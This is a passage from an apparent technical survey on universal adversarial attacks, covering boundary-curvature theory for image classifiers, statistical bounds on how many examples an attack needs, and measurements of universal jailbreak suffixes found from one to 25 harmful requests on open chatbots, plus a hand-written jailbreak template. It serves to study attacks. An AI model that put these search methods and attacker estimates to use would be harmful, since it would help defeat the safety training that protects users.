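Different networks may also share part of the subspace. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed the principal angles between LeNet's curved subspace and that of NiN, another small network trained on CIFAR-10. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any in the other, and each later one is the smallest among directions at right angles to those already chosen. The first few angles were very small, unlike those between two random subspaces. On ImageNet, they took a direction from CaffeNet's curved subspace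 and found that VGG-16's boundary also mostly curved around the images along it. A perturbation made for one network would then have a fair chance of working on the other.

### What else the curved directions do

In a companion study by much the same group, *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017) measured the decision boundary's curvature near 1,000 CIFAR-10 images on LeNet and NiN. The boundary was almost flat in most directions. They estimated the shared curved directions from 100 training images, and the boundary was much more curved along these directions than along random ones near unseen images too. The strongest directions looked like small, localized edge filters.

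They then took the top 200 curved directions and measured how much of various vectors lay inside the subspace these span. On LeNet, the share of the vector's length was:

- 0.64 for adversarial perturbations, each made for one image
- 0.25 for random noise
- 0.10 for the difference between two photographs

Noise inside the subspace changed the network's labels far more often than noise of the same size outside it, so the network is more sensitive along the curved directions. But ordinary differences between photographs lie mostly outside those directions.

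One of their results fits poorly with the curved model. Averaged over all directions, the curvature near natural images was negative, meaning that the boundary bends away from the image. Paiton and colleagues found the same tendency in newer ResNet networks trained on CIFAR-10. Negative average curvature doesn't contradict the theorem, which needs positive curvature only within one subspace. But Paiton and colleagues also found that the average tended to be negative within the subspace of directions in which the boundary is closest to each image. They chose these directions separately for each image, so their result doesn't rule out a shared subspace with positive curvature, but it does show that the boundary doesn't always curve positively in the directions where it is close.

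Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, interpret the curved directions differently, as the ones the network uses to classify. They computed average Hessians in much the same way, but separately for each class. Moving an image along a class's most positively curved direction raised that class's score until it exceeded all the others. Moving images along the most negatively curved directions took them out of the class. Moving them along the flat directions had almost no effect.

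One of the directions described by Jetley and colleagues makes the network classify CIFAR-10 images as frogs. When the frog score is plotted against the distance moved along this direction, the curves for different images have nearly the same shape and differ mainly in height. The score is therefore roughly the sum of two parts, one that depends only on the image's component along the direction and one that depends on the rest of the image. Any perturbation with a large enough component in that direction will push most images towards the frog class. Jetley and colleagues use this to explain the "dominant" labels in the 2016 experiments.

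The frog score also rises whether one adds the pattern or subtracts it. Jetley and colleagues suggest that networks learn to ignore sign because contrast can reverse in natural images. For example, a bird against a blue sky can be black or white. The symmetry may fail on handwritten digits, where the contrast is always the same. A score that rises in both directions gives the boundary the tent shape that the curved theorem requires. It could also explain how Khrulkov and Oseledets got fooling rates above 50% with a method that doesn't distinguish v from −v.

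Jetley and colleagues tested whether networks rely on the highly curved directions by removing everything else from the images. In many cases, the networks kept most of their accuracy when only a small number of these directions remained. They were much less accurate on images reduced to the flattest directions. Standard adversarial perturbations, including universal ones, were concentrated in the same directions that preserved accuracy.

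If they are right, a defender can't simply delete the weak directions. Jetley and colleagues tried a mild version of this on AlexNet, an early ImageNet network, by shrinking each image from 227 to 100 pixels a side and enlarging it again. Accuracy fell from about 58% to 48%. Adversarial perturbations made for the original network, one per image, fooled it on about 42% of images instead of 100%. Making these perturbations ten times as long, though still small relative to the image, raised the rate to 88%.

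This reading also fits the evidence that a universal perturbation dominates the network's prediction. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) reports that the network's scores for a perturbed image correlate strongly with its scores for the perturbation alone, but only weakly with its scores for the clean image.

None of this requires second derivatives. Jetley and colleagues tried a first-order method, replacing the Hessians with the singular vectors of many single-image adversarial perturbations, and saw the same pattern of accuracy. The attack by Khrulkov and Oseledets also uses only first derivatives and works with 64 images. But in the LeNet experiment, random vectors from the curved subspace had a higher fooling rate than those from the normals. The two results don't directly conflict, since Jetley and colleagues measured accuracy on reduced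 images, not the fooling rate of random vectors. Probably both methods find much the same directions, and the Hessian is better at picking out those in which a fixed sign works.

### Boundaries made of flat pieces

Many of these networks use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its decision boundary consists of flat pieces joined at edges. As Jetley and colleagues acknowledge, the curvature is zero on the pieces and undefined at the edges. The exact Hessian is zero on the flat pieces, so κ is zero and the curved theorem gives no bound.

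In practice, researchers estimate the Hessian from the change in the gradient over a small but finite distance, which measures a smoothed version of the boundary. A piecewise-linear boundary can still enclose a point, as the flat panels of a geodesic dome do. *The Geometry of Deep Networks* (2019) defines such a boundary's curvature through the angles between neighbouring pieces. The theorem can also hold for these boundaries, because its proof doesn't require H to contain second derivatives. Any quadratic surface that encloses the image's region closely enough would do. The measured κ then depends on the distance over which researchers take the differences, and a value measured close to the boundary point may be a poor guide to the shape 40 units away.

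Theorists have proved, without assuming any curvature, that universal directions exist for some simple ReLU networks. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (2021) shows that a network with random weights has an adversarial direction that depends only on its weights, not on the input, although real networks don't have random weights.

Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, deal with trained ones. Their data fall into k clusters whose centres are nearly at right angles to one another, and each cluster has one of two labels. They study a two-layer ReLU network trained by gradient flow, an idealized form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Let μⱼ be the centre of cluster j and yⱼ its label, +1 or −1. With high probability, the vector

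z = η(y₁μ₁ + y₂μ₂ + … + y_kμ_k)

for some positive η changes the network's output on almost all new inputs, if the attacker subtracts it from positive inputs and adds it to negative ones. As long as both labels have a fair share of the clusters, the length of z is at most on the order of 1/√k of the input's length, so more clusters make the network easier to fool.

The proof also shows that the weakness arises because gradient flow arrives at a network that responds to all k cluster directions wherever the input lies. The vector z contains a little of each direction, and the k small effects add up. One can build a robust network for the same data by giving each cluster its own neuron, which stays off for inputs from other clusters. A perturbation then has to be long enough to change the output through that one neuron. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai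 and Shamir, 2022) proves an earlier version of the result for the training examples themselves when these are nearly orthogonal. In its experiments, the same vector changed almost all the labels even on datasets too large for the theorem.

Like the flat model, these theorems give a universal direction whose sign depends on the label. They explain why training would create a weakness shared across inputs, but not why one vector with a fixed sign fools most images.

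Dohmatob and colleagues avoid the sign problem by counting only the inputs with one of two labels. Their lower bounds on the fooling rate depend on how well a subspace lines up with the gradients and how close the inputs are to the boundary. The bounds cover some ReLU networks and can be estimated from held-out data. In experiments on simulated data and the handwritten digits 0 and 8, they computed the main gradient direction from 1,000 examples and used it as a perturbation. The fooling rate rose quickly with the perturbation's length and stayed above the lower bound.

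They also prove that, under some conditions, an attacker needs no information about the classifier. Suppose that all inputs with one label fill a ball evenly. In high dimensions, nearly all of a ball's volume lies close to its surface, so a short step in a random direction moves most points outside. With 150,000 dimensions, their formula implies that a step of 1% of the radius moves at least 84% of the points out. Photographs don't behave like this, since random vectors longer than that fooled CaffeNet on only about 10% of them. The theorem doesn't explain why real universal perturbations depend on particular directions.

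Paiton and colleagues found that adversarial training, in which developers train a network on perturbed examples, moves the boundary further from the images and makes it flatter. They also found that more curved boundaries go with greater vulnerability. *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2019) reports that on handwritten digits, the perturbations for individual images share no common direction after adversarial training. Both changes fit the curved model, but because the training alters distance, curvature and alignment together, we can't tell from these results which matters most.

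### Text has no small steps

Nobody seems to have extended either theorem to discrete text. Both rely on perturbations of any direction and length, which tokens don't allow, so a random vector from a shared subspace will almost never correspond to an actual string. A suffix also makes the request longer instead of shifting it within the same space.

Recent work on language models avoids this problem by studying continuous quantities. *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (2026) represents a harmful prompt and its jailbreak version as two matrices of token embeddings, both the same size, and joins them by a continuous path. The jailbreak succeeds if the path preserves the harmful meaning and goes far enough that the model answers instead of refusing. This resembles a perturbation moving an image across a decision boundary, but the theorem for curved boundaries would also need many prompts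 to share the direction and the way the boundary curves.

*Computational Safety for Generative AI* (2025) comes closer to measuring the boundary's shape. It added random noise to the token vectors of prompts for Vicuna-7B, an open chatbot, and recorded how often the model still complied. Jailbreak prompts were more sensitive to the noise than harmless ones. This may be only because they lie close to the boundary, as images do when a perturbation has barely changed their label, so the result doesn't show which way the boundary bends.

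*Why Jailbreaks Succeed in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examines models that produce a whole passage by gradually refining it. In three families of these models, a single direction in the scores for refusing and complying words clearly separated harmful requests from safe ones at the first step, with 50 prompts of each kind. Such a direction fits both the flat and the curved model of the boundary. To tell these two apart, researchers would have to test whether moving different requests along the same direction, with the same sign, takes most of them across the boundary.

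## How many examples does it take to estimate a shared direction?

A few dozen examples are enough if each example's weak direction is a noisy copy of one common vector. The number needed depends on how noisy the copies are, and it can be the same for an input of 3,000 numbers as for one of 150,000. We can work this out by treating the search for an attack as a statistical problem, in which the attacker estimates something about all inputs from a sample of them. The usual guarantee for such problems is based on the number of attacks the search could have returned, and it requires far more examples than attackers have needed in practice.

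### Counting the possible attacks

Suppose an attacker picks one suffix in advance and tries it on n random requests. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that its success rate on those requests exceeds its true rate by more than t is at most e^(−2nt²). With 150 requests and t = 0.1, this chance is at most 5%.

But a search returns whichever suffix scores best, and out of many useless suffixes a few will score well by luck. The standard remedy is to multiply the chance of a lucky score by K, the number of possible suffixes. Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization*, apply the resulting bound to prompts. With probability at least 1 − δ, the success rate on the search set exceeds the true rate, for every suffix at once, by no more than

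√( (ln K + ln(1/δ)) / 2n )

There are about e^207 possible suffixes of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000. To guarantee a gap of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence, the attacker would need about 10,500 requests. With 25 requests, the formula's bound on the gap is 2.05, which guarantees nothing because two success rates can't differ by more than 1. For images, the same guarantee takes about 23 million photographs if each of the 150,000 numbers in a photograph can change by any whole number from −10 to 10.

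A better proof can't fix this for every model. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a guarantee covering all models and all tasks needs a number of examples that grows roughly in proportion to the prompt's length. For the worst case, the paper constructs a transformer and a set of requests where each search set has its own prompt that works on that set and almost nowhere else. By its formula, 11 tokens are enough to do this to 25 requests, with a gap of at least 0.9. Shortness alone therefore can't explain why universal suffixes generalize, and the explanation has to involve something that real models have and this constructed one lacks.

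One option is to stop treating all prompts as equally likely. A PAC-Bayes bound replaces ln K with a penalty that is larger the less probable the chosen prompt was under a distribution fixed beforehand. Akinwande and colleagues take that distribution from a language model. For a classifier that uses text prompts to label ImageNet photographs, they guaranteed an error of at most 32%, within 6 points of the measured error. In *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025) got a guarantee from only 150 to 300 examples by first giving the language model a description of the task. Their best prompt, "Is this hate speech?", had a guaranteed error of at most 46.8% and a measured error of 11.2%.

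These bounds are tighter for prompts to which a language model assigns high probability. Suffixes from automated search are usually gibberish, so their penalty can easily be 207 or more, and the bound is then no better than counting. Even for "Is this hate speech?", which has a penalty of 17.4, the PAC-Bayes formula that Akinwande and colleagues use would require about 1,500 examples for a gap of 0.1. *On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Learners* (2026) has a newer bound of the same type, which also shrinks as examples are added. For images, *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) uses the limited size of the change a patch can make to bound the generalization gap of an attack that pastes one patch onto every person in a picture. None of these bounds takes into account that different inputs might share a weakness.

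### Averaging out the noise

Suppose now that the weak direction of example i is

aᵢ = μ + εᵢ

where μ is common to all inputs and εᵢ is noise, independent from one example to the next and zero on average. Let T be the total variance of the noise, which is its average squared length. If the attacker averages n of these directions, the result is μ plus some leftover noise, and the survey *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions* (2019) gives the average squared length of this leftover as T/n. As long as the noise is spread over many dimensions, the leftover is almost at right angles to μ. The attacker's estimate is then the long side of a right triangle whose short sides are ‖μ‖ and √(T/n), and its cosine with μ is about

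1 / √(1 + T/(n‖μ‖²))

As an illustration, let T = 9‖μ‖², so the noise in a single example is typically three times as long as μ:

| Examples averaged | Cosine with μ | Average push on a search example, relative to a new one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 10 |
| 10 | 0.73 | 1.9 |
| 32 | 0.88 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 1.1 |

The last column measures overfitting. The estimate includes some of each search example's own noise, so it pushes search examples further along their weak directions than it pushes new ones. The difference is tenfold with one search example and mostly gone with 32.

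Any two of the directions in this illustration are nearly orthogonal, with a cosine of about 0.1, but 32 of them are enough to recover μ quite well. More examples add little after that. To have the same average effect as a perturbation along μ, a perturbation along the estimate must be 3.2 times as long with one example, 1.13 times with 32 and 1.04 times with 100. Khrulkov and Oseledets likewise gained little from using more than 16 images.

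The number of dimensions affects the formula only through T, the total noise across all dimensions. Noise spread over 150,000 dimensions harms the estimate as much as the same total noise in 100. If the attacker scales every direction to length one, ‖μ‖² + T is always 1, so extra dimensions can't increase this sum. Fitting 150,000 numbers to a few dozen examples can therefore work. The attacker gets nearly every number slightly wrong, but the errors are unrelated to μ and mostly cancel when the perturbation acts on a new image.

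The survey also bounds the chance that a sample gives an unusually large error. For normally distributed noise, that chance depends mainly on the largest variance in any single direction, which can be far smaller than T. If the noise in the illustration is spread evenly over 100 dimensions, the error with 32 examples is typically 0.53 times the length of μ, and the chance that it exceeds 0.66 times that length is at most 5%. An ordinary average is less accurate when a few examples have very large gradients, which is another reason to scale the directions first.

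Someone attacking a chatbot can't average requests and has to choose among suffixes, but a shared direction still helps. If each suffix pushes all requests the same distance along one direction, and the model complies once the push exceeds a threshold that differs between requests, then a stronger suffix works wherever a weaker one does. On 25 requests, all e^207 suffixes together can then produce only 26 different patterns of success and failure, out of 33 million possible ones. A suffix's success rate is the share of requests whose threshold lies below its push. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality bounds the error in these shares for all thresholds at once. It cuts the number of requests needed for an error of at most 0.1 from 10,500 to 150, the same number as if the attacker had picked the suffix in advance. With 25 requests, the error is at most about 0.25. Real suffixes won't follow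 this strict order, but the closer they come to it, the less a search can overfit.

### From an average to a singular vector

An average is useless if half the directions point one way along a line and half point the other way, as they do for images on opposite sides of a flat boundary. The top singular vector still gives the line. To compute it, we can scale each weak direction to a unit vector u and take the average M of the matrices uuᵀ, which are the same for u and −u. The top eigenvector v of M fits the directions best, and its eigenvalue λ is their average squared cosine with v. If λ is 1, all the directions lie along one line.

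The effective rank of M is the sum of its eigenvalues divided by the largest, λ. Since the eigenvalues add up to 1, the effective rank r is 1/λ. The textbook *An Introduction to Matrix Concentration Inequalities* (2015) calls this quantity the intrinsic dimension and interprets it as the number of dimensions in which a matrix has significant content. With λ = 0.1, the effective rank is 10, even if the remaining 90% of the eigenvalue sum is spread over 150,000 dimensions.

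Matrix concentration is the study of how far a matrix averaged from a sample is likely to be from the true one. Koltchinskii and Lounici (2014), in *Concentration Inequalities and Moment Bounds for Sample Covariance Operators*, show that for normally distributed data the expected error is, up to a constant factor,

λ × (the larger of √(r/n) and r/n)

An older bound has the full dimension d in place of the effective rank r. For photographs with an effective rank of 10, the new bound has 10 where the older one has 150,000.

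We also need to know how far an error in M can turn its top eigenvector. By the Davis–Kahan theorem, the sine of the angle between the estimated and true eigenvectors is at most twice the error divided by the gap between the two largest eigenvalues. *Spectral Methods for Data Science* (2020) compares the gap to signal strength and the error to noise. *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians* (Yu and Wang, 2014) requires only the gap in the true matrix, which makes the theorem easier to apply to samples. *Davis-Kahan Theorem under a moderate gap condition* (Tran and Vu, 2025) improves the bound for moderate gaps when the error is unrelated to the matrix.

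If the top two eigenvalues are nearly equal, a small error can turn the estimate from one eigenvector most of the way to the other. But any mixture of the two works about as well for an attacker as either one. Whatever the gap between the eigenvalues, the estimated vector's average squared cosine with the weak directions of new inputs is at least λ minus twice the error. This is consistent with Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' finding that reordering their images produced nearly orthogonal perturbations.

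### An attack from 64 images

Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2020), in *Universalization of Any Adversarial Attack using Very Few Test Examples*, turned this reasoning into an attack:

1. For each image in the search set, compute an ordinary adversarial perturbation, made for that image alone.
2. Scale these perturbations to length one and stack them as the rows of a matrix.
3. Take the top singular vector and scale it to the length wanted.

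The experiments used three kinds of individual perturbations: the gradient, the signs of the gradient's entries, and the output of DeepFool. On three ImageNet networks, 64 images worked as well as 128 or 1,024. On CIFAR-10, 100 images did about as well as 10,000.

The perturbations were weak, however. At 4% of the average image's length, close to the usual cap, they fooled VGG-16, VGG-19 and ResNet50 on 9 to 13% of images. At 14%, where the change is easier to see, they fooled them on 24 to 38%. The original search by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues did about as well with the same 64 images, but Khrulkov and Oseledets had already reached 44 to 60% on these networks, also with 64 images.

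Using 1,024 images instead of 64 didn't improve the rates, so sampling error can't be what kept them low. Sixty-four images were enough to estimate the top singular vector well, but that vector isn't the best perturbation. More examples help a search estimate its chosen direction more accurately, but getting a better attack from the same examples requires searching for a better direction.

Kamath and colleagues also prove two theorems. One gives a lower bound on the fooling rate:

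fooling rate ≥ (fooling rate of the individual perturbations) − (1 − λ)/(1 − δ²)

Here δ is any positive number below √λ, and the universal perturbation is 1/δ times as long as the longest individual one. If the individual perturbations always work, λ = 0.5 and δ = 0.3 guarantee a success rate of 45% at 3.3 times that length.

The theorem assumes that any perturbation with a large enough component along an image's own adversarial perturbation also fools the network on that image. This holds if the boundary is flat, as in the previous section, or curves around the image. The proof also doesn't determine the perturbation's sign, so it guarantees only half of the stated rate for a fixed sign. The guaranteed rate never exceeds λ for any choice of δ. If the weak directions were spread evenly over 100 dimensions, λ would be 0.01 and the theorem would guarantee at most 1%. The theorem is therefore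 informative only when one direction dominates, but the CaffeNet experiments suggest that the weak directions span a subspace with many dimensions.

The other theorem covers the size of the search set. If the second eigenvalue of M is smaller than λ by at least γλ, then a number of images on the order of

r ln(d) / ε²

is enough, with constant probability, to put the estimated vector within ε/γ of the true one. The dimension d appears only inside a logarithm. Going from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet multiplies the length of an image by 49 but the required number of images by only 1.5, if r stays the same. The theorem still asks for too many. For photographs with r = 10 and ε = 0.2, and with the unstated constant set to 1, it requires about 3,000. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are weaker than what they observed.

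A newer theorem in *On the Fragility of AI-Based Channel Decoders under Small Channel Perturbations* has large explicit constants. With gradients of length at most one, signals of 128 numbers and an eigenvalue gap of 0.1, it takes about 118,000 signals to guarantee, with 95% probability, an estimate within 30 degrees of the top eigenvector. The attack itself worked well on one decoder, using the top eigenvector of gradients from 50 batches of signals. A perturbation in that direction, a thousandth of the signal's length, raised the failure rate from one block in 17,000 to one in 190. A universal perturbation found by gradient search raised it to one in 510, and random noise to one in 3,800. The theory explains why the dimension hardly affects the number of examples needed, but it can't yet predict that 64 are enough.

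### When a few examples would fail

A few examples would not be enough if the inputs fell into groups with unrelated weak directions. With ten equally common groups, a search set of ten random examples has a 35% chance of missing any given group, and a set of 32 has a 3% chance. Even if the set includes every group, a single vector has to cover ten directions at right angles to each other. It must be about 3.2 times as long to push each group as far as a perturbation made for that group alone, and adding examples doesn't reduce the length needed.

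ImageNet's 1,000 classes do not each have their own unrelated direction. If they did, a perturbation computed from 64 images could work on at most 64 classes, or about 6% of photographs, but Khrulkov and Oseledets reached 60% on VGG-19. Each class may still add a component of its own to a direction that all of them share. This is one possible reason that the attack in *Universal Adversarial Training* (2018) became much more successful on ImageNet once the number of search images exceeded the number of classes.

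A search would also fail if the singular values fell slowly. If all of them are small, no single direction fits more than a few inputs, so estimating the best one accurately doesn't help the attacker. By itself, a small gap between the top two values only makes the result unstable, which the attacker can tolerate.

The third danger is a search set drawn from one narrow topic. The formula assumes that the noise is independent between examples, but requests about the same topic may share part of it. Suppose that 3‖μ‖² of the total variance of 9‖μ‖² is shared by requests on the same topic, and the other 6‖μ‖² is independent. With 32 requests from one topic, the estimate's cosine with μ is 0.49, and even with unlimited requests from that topic it is only 0.50. With 32 requests spread evenly over eight topics, it is 0.80. Testing on held-out requests from the same topic would not reveal the problem,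 because the attack would work well on them.

Someone with full access to the model can check most of this before running a search. For directions of length one, the average cosine between pairs of examples estimates ‖μ‖², and hence T. An average of 0.1 gives the ratio of 9 used above. An average of 0.01 gives 99, and then it takes about 350 examples to reach the cosine that 32 gave before. They can also split the examples in half and compare the two averages. In the illustration, the averages of two separate sets of 32 examples should have a cosine of about 0.78. Comparing averages from different topics shows how much of the variation comes from the topic.

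The singular values give the effective rank and the gap, but small samples make a shared direction look stronger than it is. With 32 examples, the measured λ can't be lower than 1/32, even if the directions have nothing in common. *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (2026) reports that subspaces computed from one image model's gradients transfer well to models with different designs and training data, so an attacker who can only send queries can compute them on a public model.

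These measurements don't include an input's distance from the decision boundary, so they can't predict a fooling rate on their own. Khrulkov and Oseledets compared the largest singular value of a hidden layer with the fooling rate of the resulting perturbation, and they suggest using this value as a measure of a network's robustness. For language models, the counterpart of μ is the difference between the average activations of refused and answered requests, and researchers can estimate it the same way.

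## How few requests does a universal text attack need?

One harmful request can be enough to find a suffix that also works on many others. On one open chatbot, the best of 50 suffixes found this way worked on 92% of requests. The typical suffix from one request works on far fewer, and searching on ten requests at once usually finds a better one. Most of these measurements come from small open models whose weights the attacker can read. On models that resist the search, the number of requests hardly matters, because the suffix often fails even on the requests used to find it.

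### From 2,000 examples to 25

Early searches for text attacks used large sets of examples. When Wallace and colleagues attacked a model that answers questions about a paragraph, they used 2,000 examples to find strings that would make it give an answer chosen in advance. On new paragraphs, the strings succeeded for nearly half of the "who", "when" and "where" questions. For some tasks, a single word was enough. When a model judged whether one sentence follows from another, any one of five words cut its accuracy from 89% to less than 2% on pairs where the sentence does follow.

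Four years later, Zou and colleagues needed only 25 requests. Their search starts with an arbitrary suffix and replaces one token at a time. It uses the model's gradients to shortlist replacements and keeps the one that makes compliant answers most likely across the 25 requests. The suffix they found for Vicuna-7B worked on all 25 and on 98 of 100 held-out requests. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, a Meta chatbot, the rates were 88% and 84%.

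These gaps are far smaller than the theory guarantees. The counting bound in the previous section needs about 10,500 requests to guarantee a gap of at most 10 points. Weaker searches didn't overfit either. An older method found a suffix for Llama-2 that worked on 36% of the search set and 35% of the held-out requests. Zou and colleagues tried four search methods on the two models, and the held-out rate was never more than 4 points below the search-set rate.

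Using many requests may also help the search itself. Zou and colleagues made a separate suffix for each of 100 requests to Llama-2, and only 56% worked on the request they were made for. The shared suffix had a higher success rate, even on requests that weren't used to find it. Its search took more computation, but the extra requests may also have kept it from getting stuck on the wording of any single one.

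The held-out requests came from the same list as the search set, so this test might not reveal that an attack works only on the list's most common topics. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, point out that 25 of the list's roughly 500 requests contain the word "bomb". They selected a more varied set of 50, searched on half and tested on the other half. They also tested on 418 requests from four other lists, including one about hate speech and one about controversial topics.

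On each of four models that had learned to refuse by imitating example answers, the suffixes worked better on the 25 unseen requests than on the 25 in the search set, though sometimes only slightly. The success rate was almost as high on three of the four other lists of requests and lower on the fourth. All the requests were similar in length, so the suffixes might do worse on long ones.

The search failed on other models, which developers had trained on comparisons between better and worse answers, a method called preference optimization. On Llama-2-13B-Chat, three suffixes raised the rate of harmful answers by an average of only 4 percentage points, even though Meade and colleagues had spent up to 24 hours searching for each one on that same model. Two of three suffixes made for a pair of Llama-2 models produced no harmful answers. As with the hardened model in the first section, the search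 did not find a working attack whose generalization could be tested.

Differences in scoring may explain part of the gap from the 84% that Zou and colleagues reported for a smaller Llama-2 model. They counted any reasonable attempt to comply, while Meade and colleagues used a classifier to check whether the answer was harmful. Scoring also affected the results in Akar (2026), *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, where suffixes were searched on 22 prompts and tested on 22 others. Suffixes meant to prevent refusal did well when success meant avoiding a list of refusal phrases, but only partly succeeded under a stricter classifier. Akar also searched for a suffix that makes a model answer in German, and it generalized well to new prompts, so a small search set can be enough for behaviours unrelated to safety training.

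### Suffixes from a single request

Ben-Tov and colleagues ran 300 searches on Gemma 2, a Google model with 2 billion parameters, using a different request each time. They added strings from intermediate steps of these searches to get 1,200 suffixes, then tested them on 741 requests. Most of these suffixes, which the first section also discusses, worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20 to 60%. Many suffixes came from the same search as others, so there were fewer than 1,200 independent attempts.

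Huang, Shah and colleagues (2025) independently found in *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* that suffixes developed for one request also work on others, contrary to the common belief that such attacks work only on the request they were made for.

Ben-Tov and colleagues measured the average suffix in a separate experiment on three models. They picked ten requests, searched on each one separately, and repeated this with three random seeds. The average universality scores were:

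- 11% on Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters)
- 2% on Llama 3.1 (8 billion)
- 35% on Qwen 2.5 (1.5 billion)

The average for Llama 3.1 may be no better than no attack, since a meaningless suffix scores 2% on a newer Google model, described below. The comparison is rough because that figure comes from a different model and a slightly different score. It also suggests that the "more than 2%" for most Gemma 2 suffixes could be only a small improvement over a meaningless suffix. The averages of 11% and 35% and the scores of the strongest suffixes are well above 2%.

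The search can also find better attacks using the same single request. Ben-Tov and colleagues changed it to favour suffixes that strongly exploit the mechanism they had identified, which involves the model's attention. This raised the averages to 21% on Gemma 2, 9% on Llama 3.1 and 39% on Qwen 2.5, without extra computation. The gain on Llama 3.1 shows that one request contained enough information for a better attack than the standard search had found.

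Some of the most striking figures are for the best suffix out of many. The 92% at the start of this section comes from an earlier version of *Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, by Huang and colleagues, and is for the best of 50 suffixes found on Llama-2, each from one request. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) describes 100 single-request suffixes for a small Qwen model, from which the researchers picked one that worked on a wide range of requests. They found it difficult to get suffixes that worked across both requests and models.

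An attacker needs only one good suffix, so the best of 50, each found from a single request, is a fair measure of the threat. But the attack as a whole uses more than one request, because the attacker has to test the suffixes on other requests to find the best one, and these also count as examples. The test doesn't need many requests. With 25, the attacker can usually tell apart a suffix that works on 40% of all requests and one that works on 11%. An attacker who searches on 50 single requests can reuse the same 50 for the test, but has to run the model many more times. The best suffix's score will be somewhat too high unless the attacker measures it again on fresh requests.

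### One request against ten

A search on ten requests costs about as much computation as ten searches on one request each. Ben-Tov and colleagues used this to compare the two at equal cost. In each of three runs per model, they searched on all ten requests together and checked whether any of the ten single-request suffixes had a higher universality score:

| Model | Average score of a single-request suffix | Runs in which at least one beat the ten-request suffix | Share of single-request suffixes that beat it |
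|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 11% | 0 of 3 | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 | 2% | 2 of 3 | 37.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 35% | 3 of 3 | 34% |

The middle column makes the single-request searches look better than they are, because it compares the best of their ten suffixes with only one other. If the number of requests made no difference, each of the eleven suffixes would be equally likely to come first, and one of the ten would win 91% of the time. Three wins out of three on Qwen 2.5 would then not be unusual.

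The last column is a fairer test. If the number of requests made no difference, each single-request suffix would have an even chance of beating the ten-request one. All three shares are below half, so ten requests probably give a better suffix than a typical single request. But each model has only three ten-request suffixes, so the evidence is strong only for Gemma 2, where none of the 30 single-request suffixes beat the ten-request one.

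The two wins on Llama 3.1 mean little because the losing suffixes must also have been weak. If single-request suffixes average 2.1% and 37.5% of them beat a ten-request suffix, the suffixes they beat can't have scored more than about 6% on average. On Qwen 2.5, however, a single request often produced a strong suffix, and luck in the search seems to have mattered about as much as the number of requests.

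*TROPT* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2026) reports a larger comparison, between a basic suffix search and eight modified versions, on Gemma 3, a Google model with 12 billion parameters. Each version produced 45 suffixes from single requests and seven from sets of ten. Ben-Tov and Sharif then tested every suffix on 100 held-out requests. Their universality score is the average grade of the answers, from 0 to 100%, rather than the share that pass a threshold, so it can't be compared directly with the scores in the table.

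Using ten requests instead of one raised universality for most versions of the search. The benefit was large for two versions that did worse than the basic search with one request but reached about 1.5 times its median score with ten. The extra requests seem to have kept these two versions from producing suffixes that overfit to a single request.

Improving the search also helped. With only one request, changing the search's target answer raised the median score to more than 1.5 times that of the basic search. Combining the same change with ten requests raised it to about 2.9 times the basic median. Similarly, for images, better searches found much stronger perturbations using the same 500 photographs.

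When Ben-Tov and Sharif added the attention objective from the 2025 work to two of the stronger versions, universality rose when the search used one request but fell when it used ten. One possible reason is that the objective and the additional requests are redundant, since both push the search away from the details of a single request.

These comparisons cover one, ten and 25 requests, mostly on different models and with different scores. Nobody seems to have measured a full curve for text, like the one for GoogLeNet, by enlarging the search set while keeping the model and the search fixed.

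### A template that needs no search

Ben-Tov and Sharif also tested two prompts without any search. The universality score on Gemma 3 was 2% when they added a row of exclamation marks to each request, and 72% when they also placed both inside a jailbreak template that other researchers had written by hand.

Only certain strings work as universal suffixes, and the search finds them. The 2% figure rules out the explanation that any strange string at the end of a request confuses the model into answering.

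The template alone scored 72%. When Ben-Tov and Sharif ran searches inside it with one request, the resulting strings added at most about 6 points. With ten requests, two of the versions that used the template scored lower than the template alone. Someone who saw only the final score of such an attack, and not the template's own score, could easily conclude that one request had been enough to find a string that works on most others, when nearly all of the success came from the template.

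The template worked on most requests even though nobody had used any example requests to fit it to Gemma 3. Its writers relied on general knowledge of how chatbots respond to instructions, which applies to nearly every request. Search examples are therefore only one source of information about the weaknesses that a model shows across inputs. The image attacks that use no photographs support a similar conclusion, though their information came from the network's weights.

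Wallace and colleagues had seen a hint of this in 2019, when they searched for a string that would make GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, produce racist text whatever the user wrote next. They first ran the search with a collection of tweets as the users' text. They later got similar results with no user text, using only 30 handwritten examples of the output they wanted.

The test on Gemma 3 used no examples to find the attack, but the template's writers had probably learned from many requests while developing it and showing that it worked on several models. The template is also long and explicit, while the suffixes are short and mostly gibberish. The two may exploit different weaknesses, so the template's success doesn't explain why a gibberish string found using one request works on hundreds of others. The template's length and explicit layout may also make it easier to detect.

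In one of the eight modified versions, the search started from a handwritten instruction to comply instead of a random string. This more than doubled the median score from a single request, but the results varied much more from run to run.

### Fifty examples against a detector

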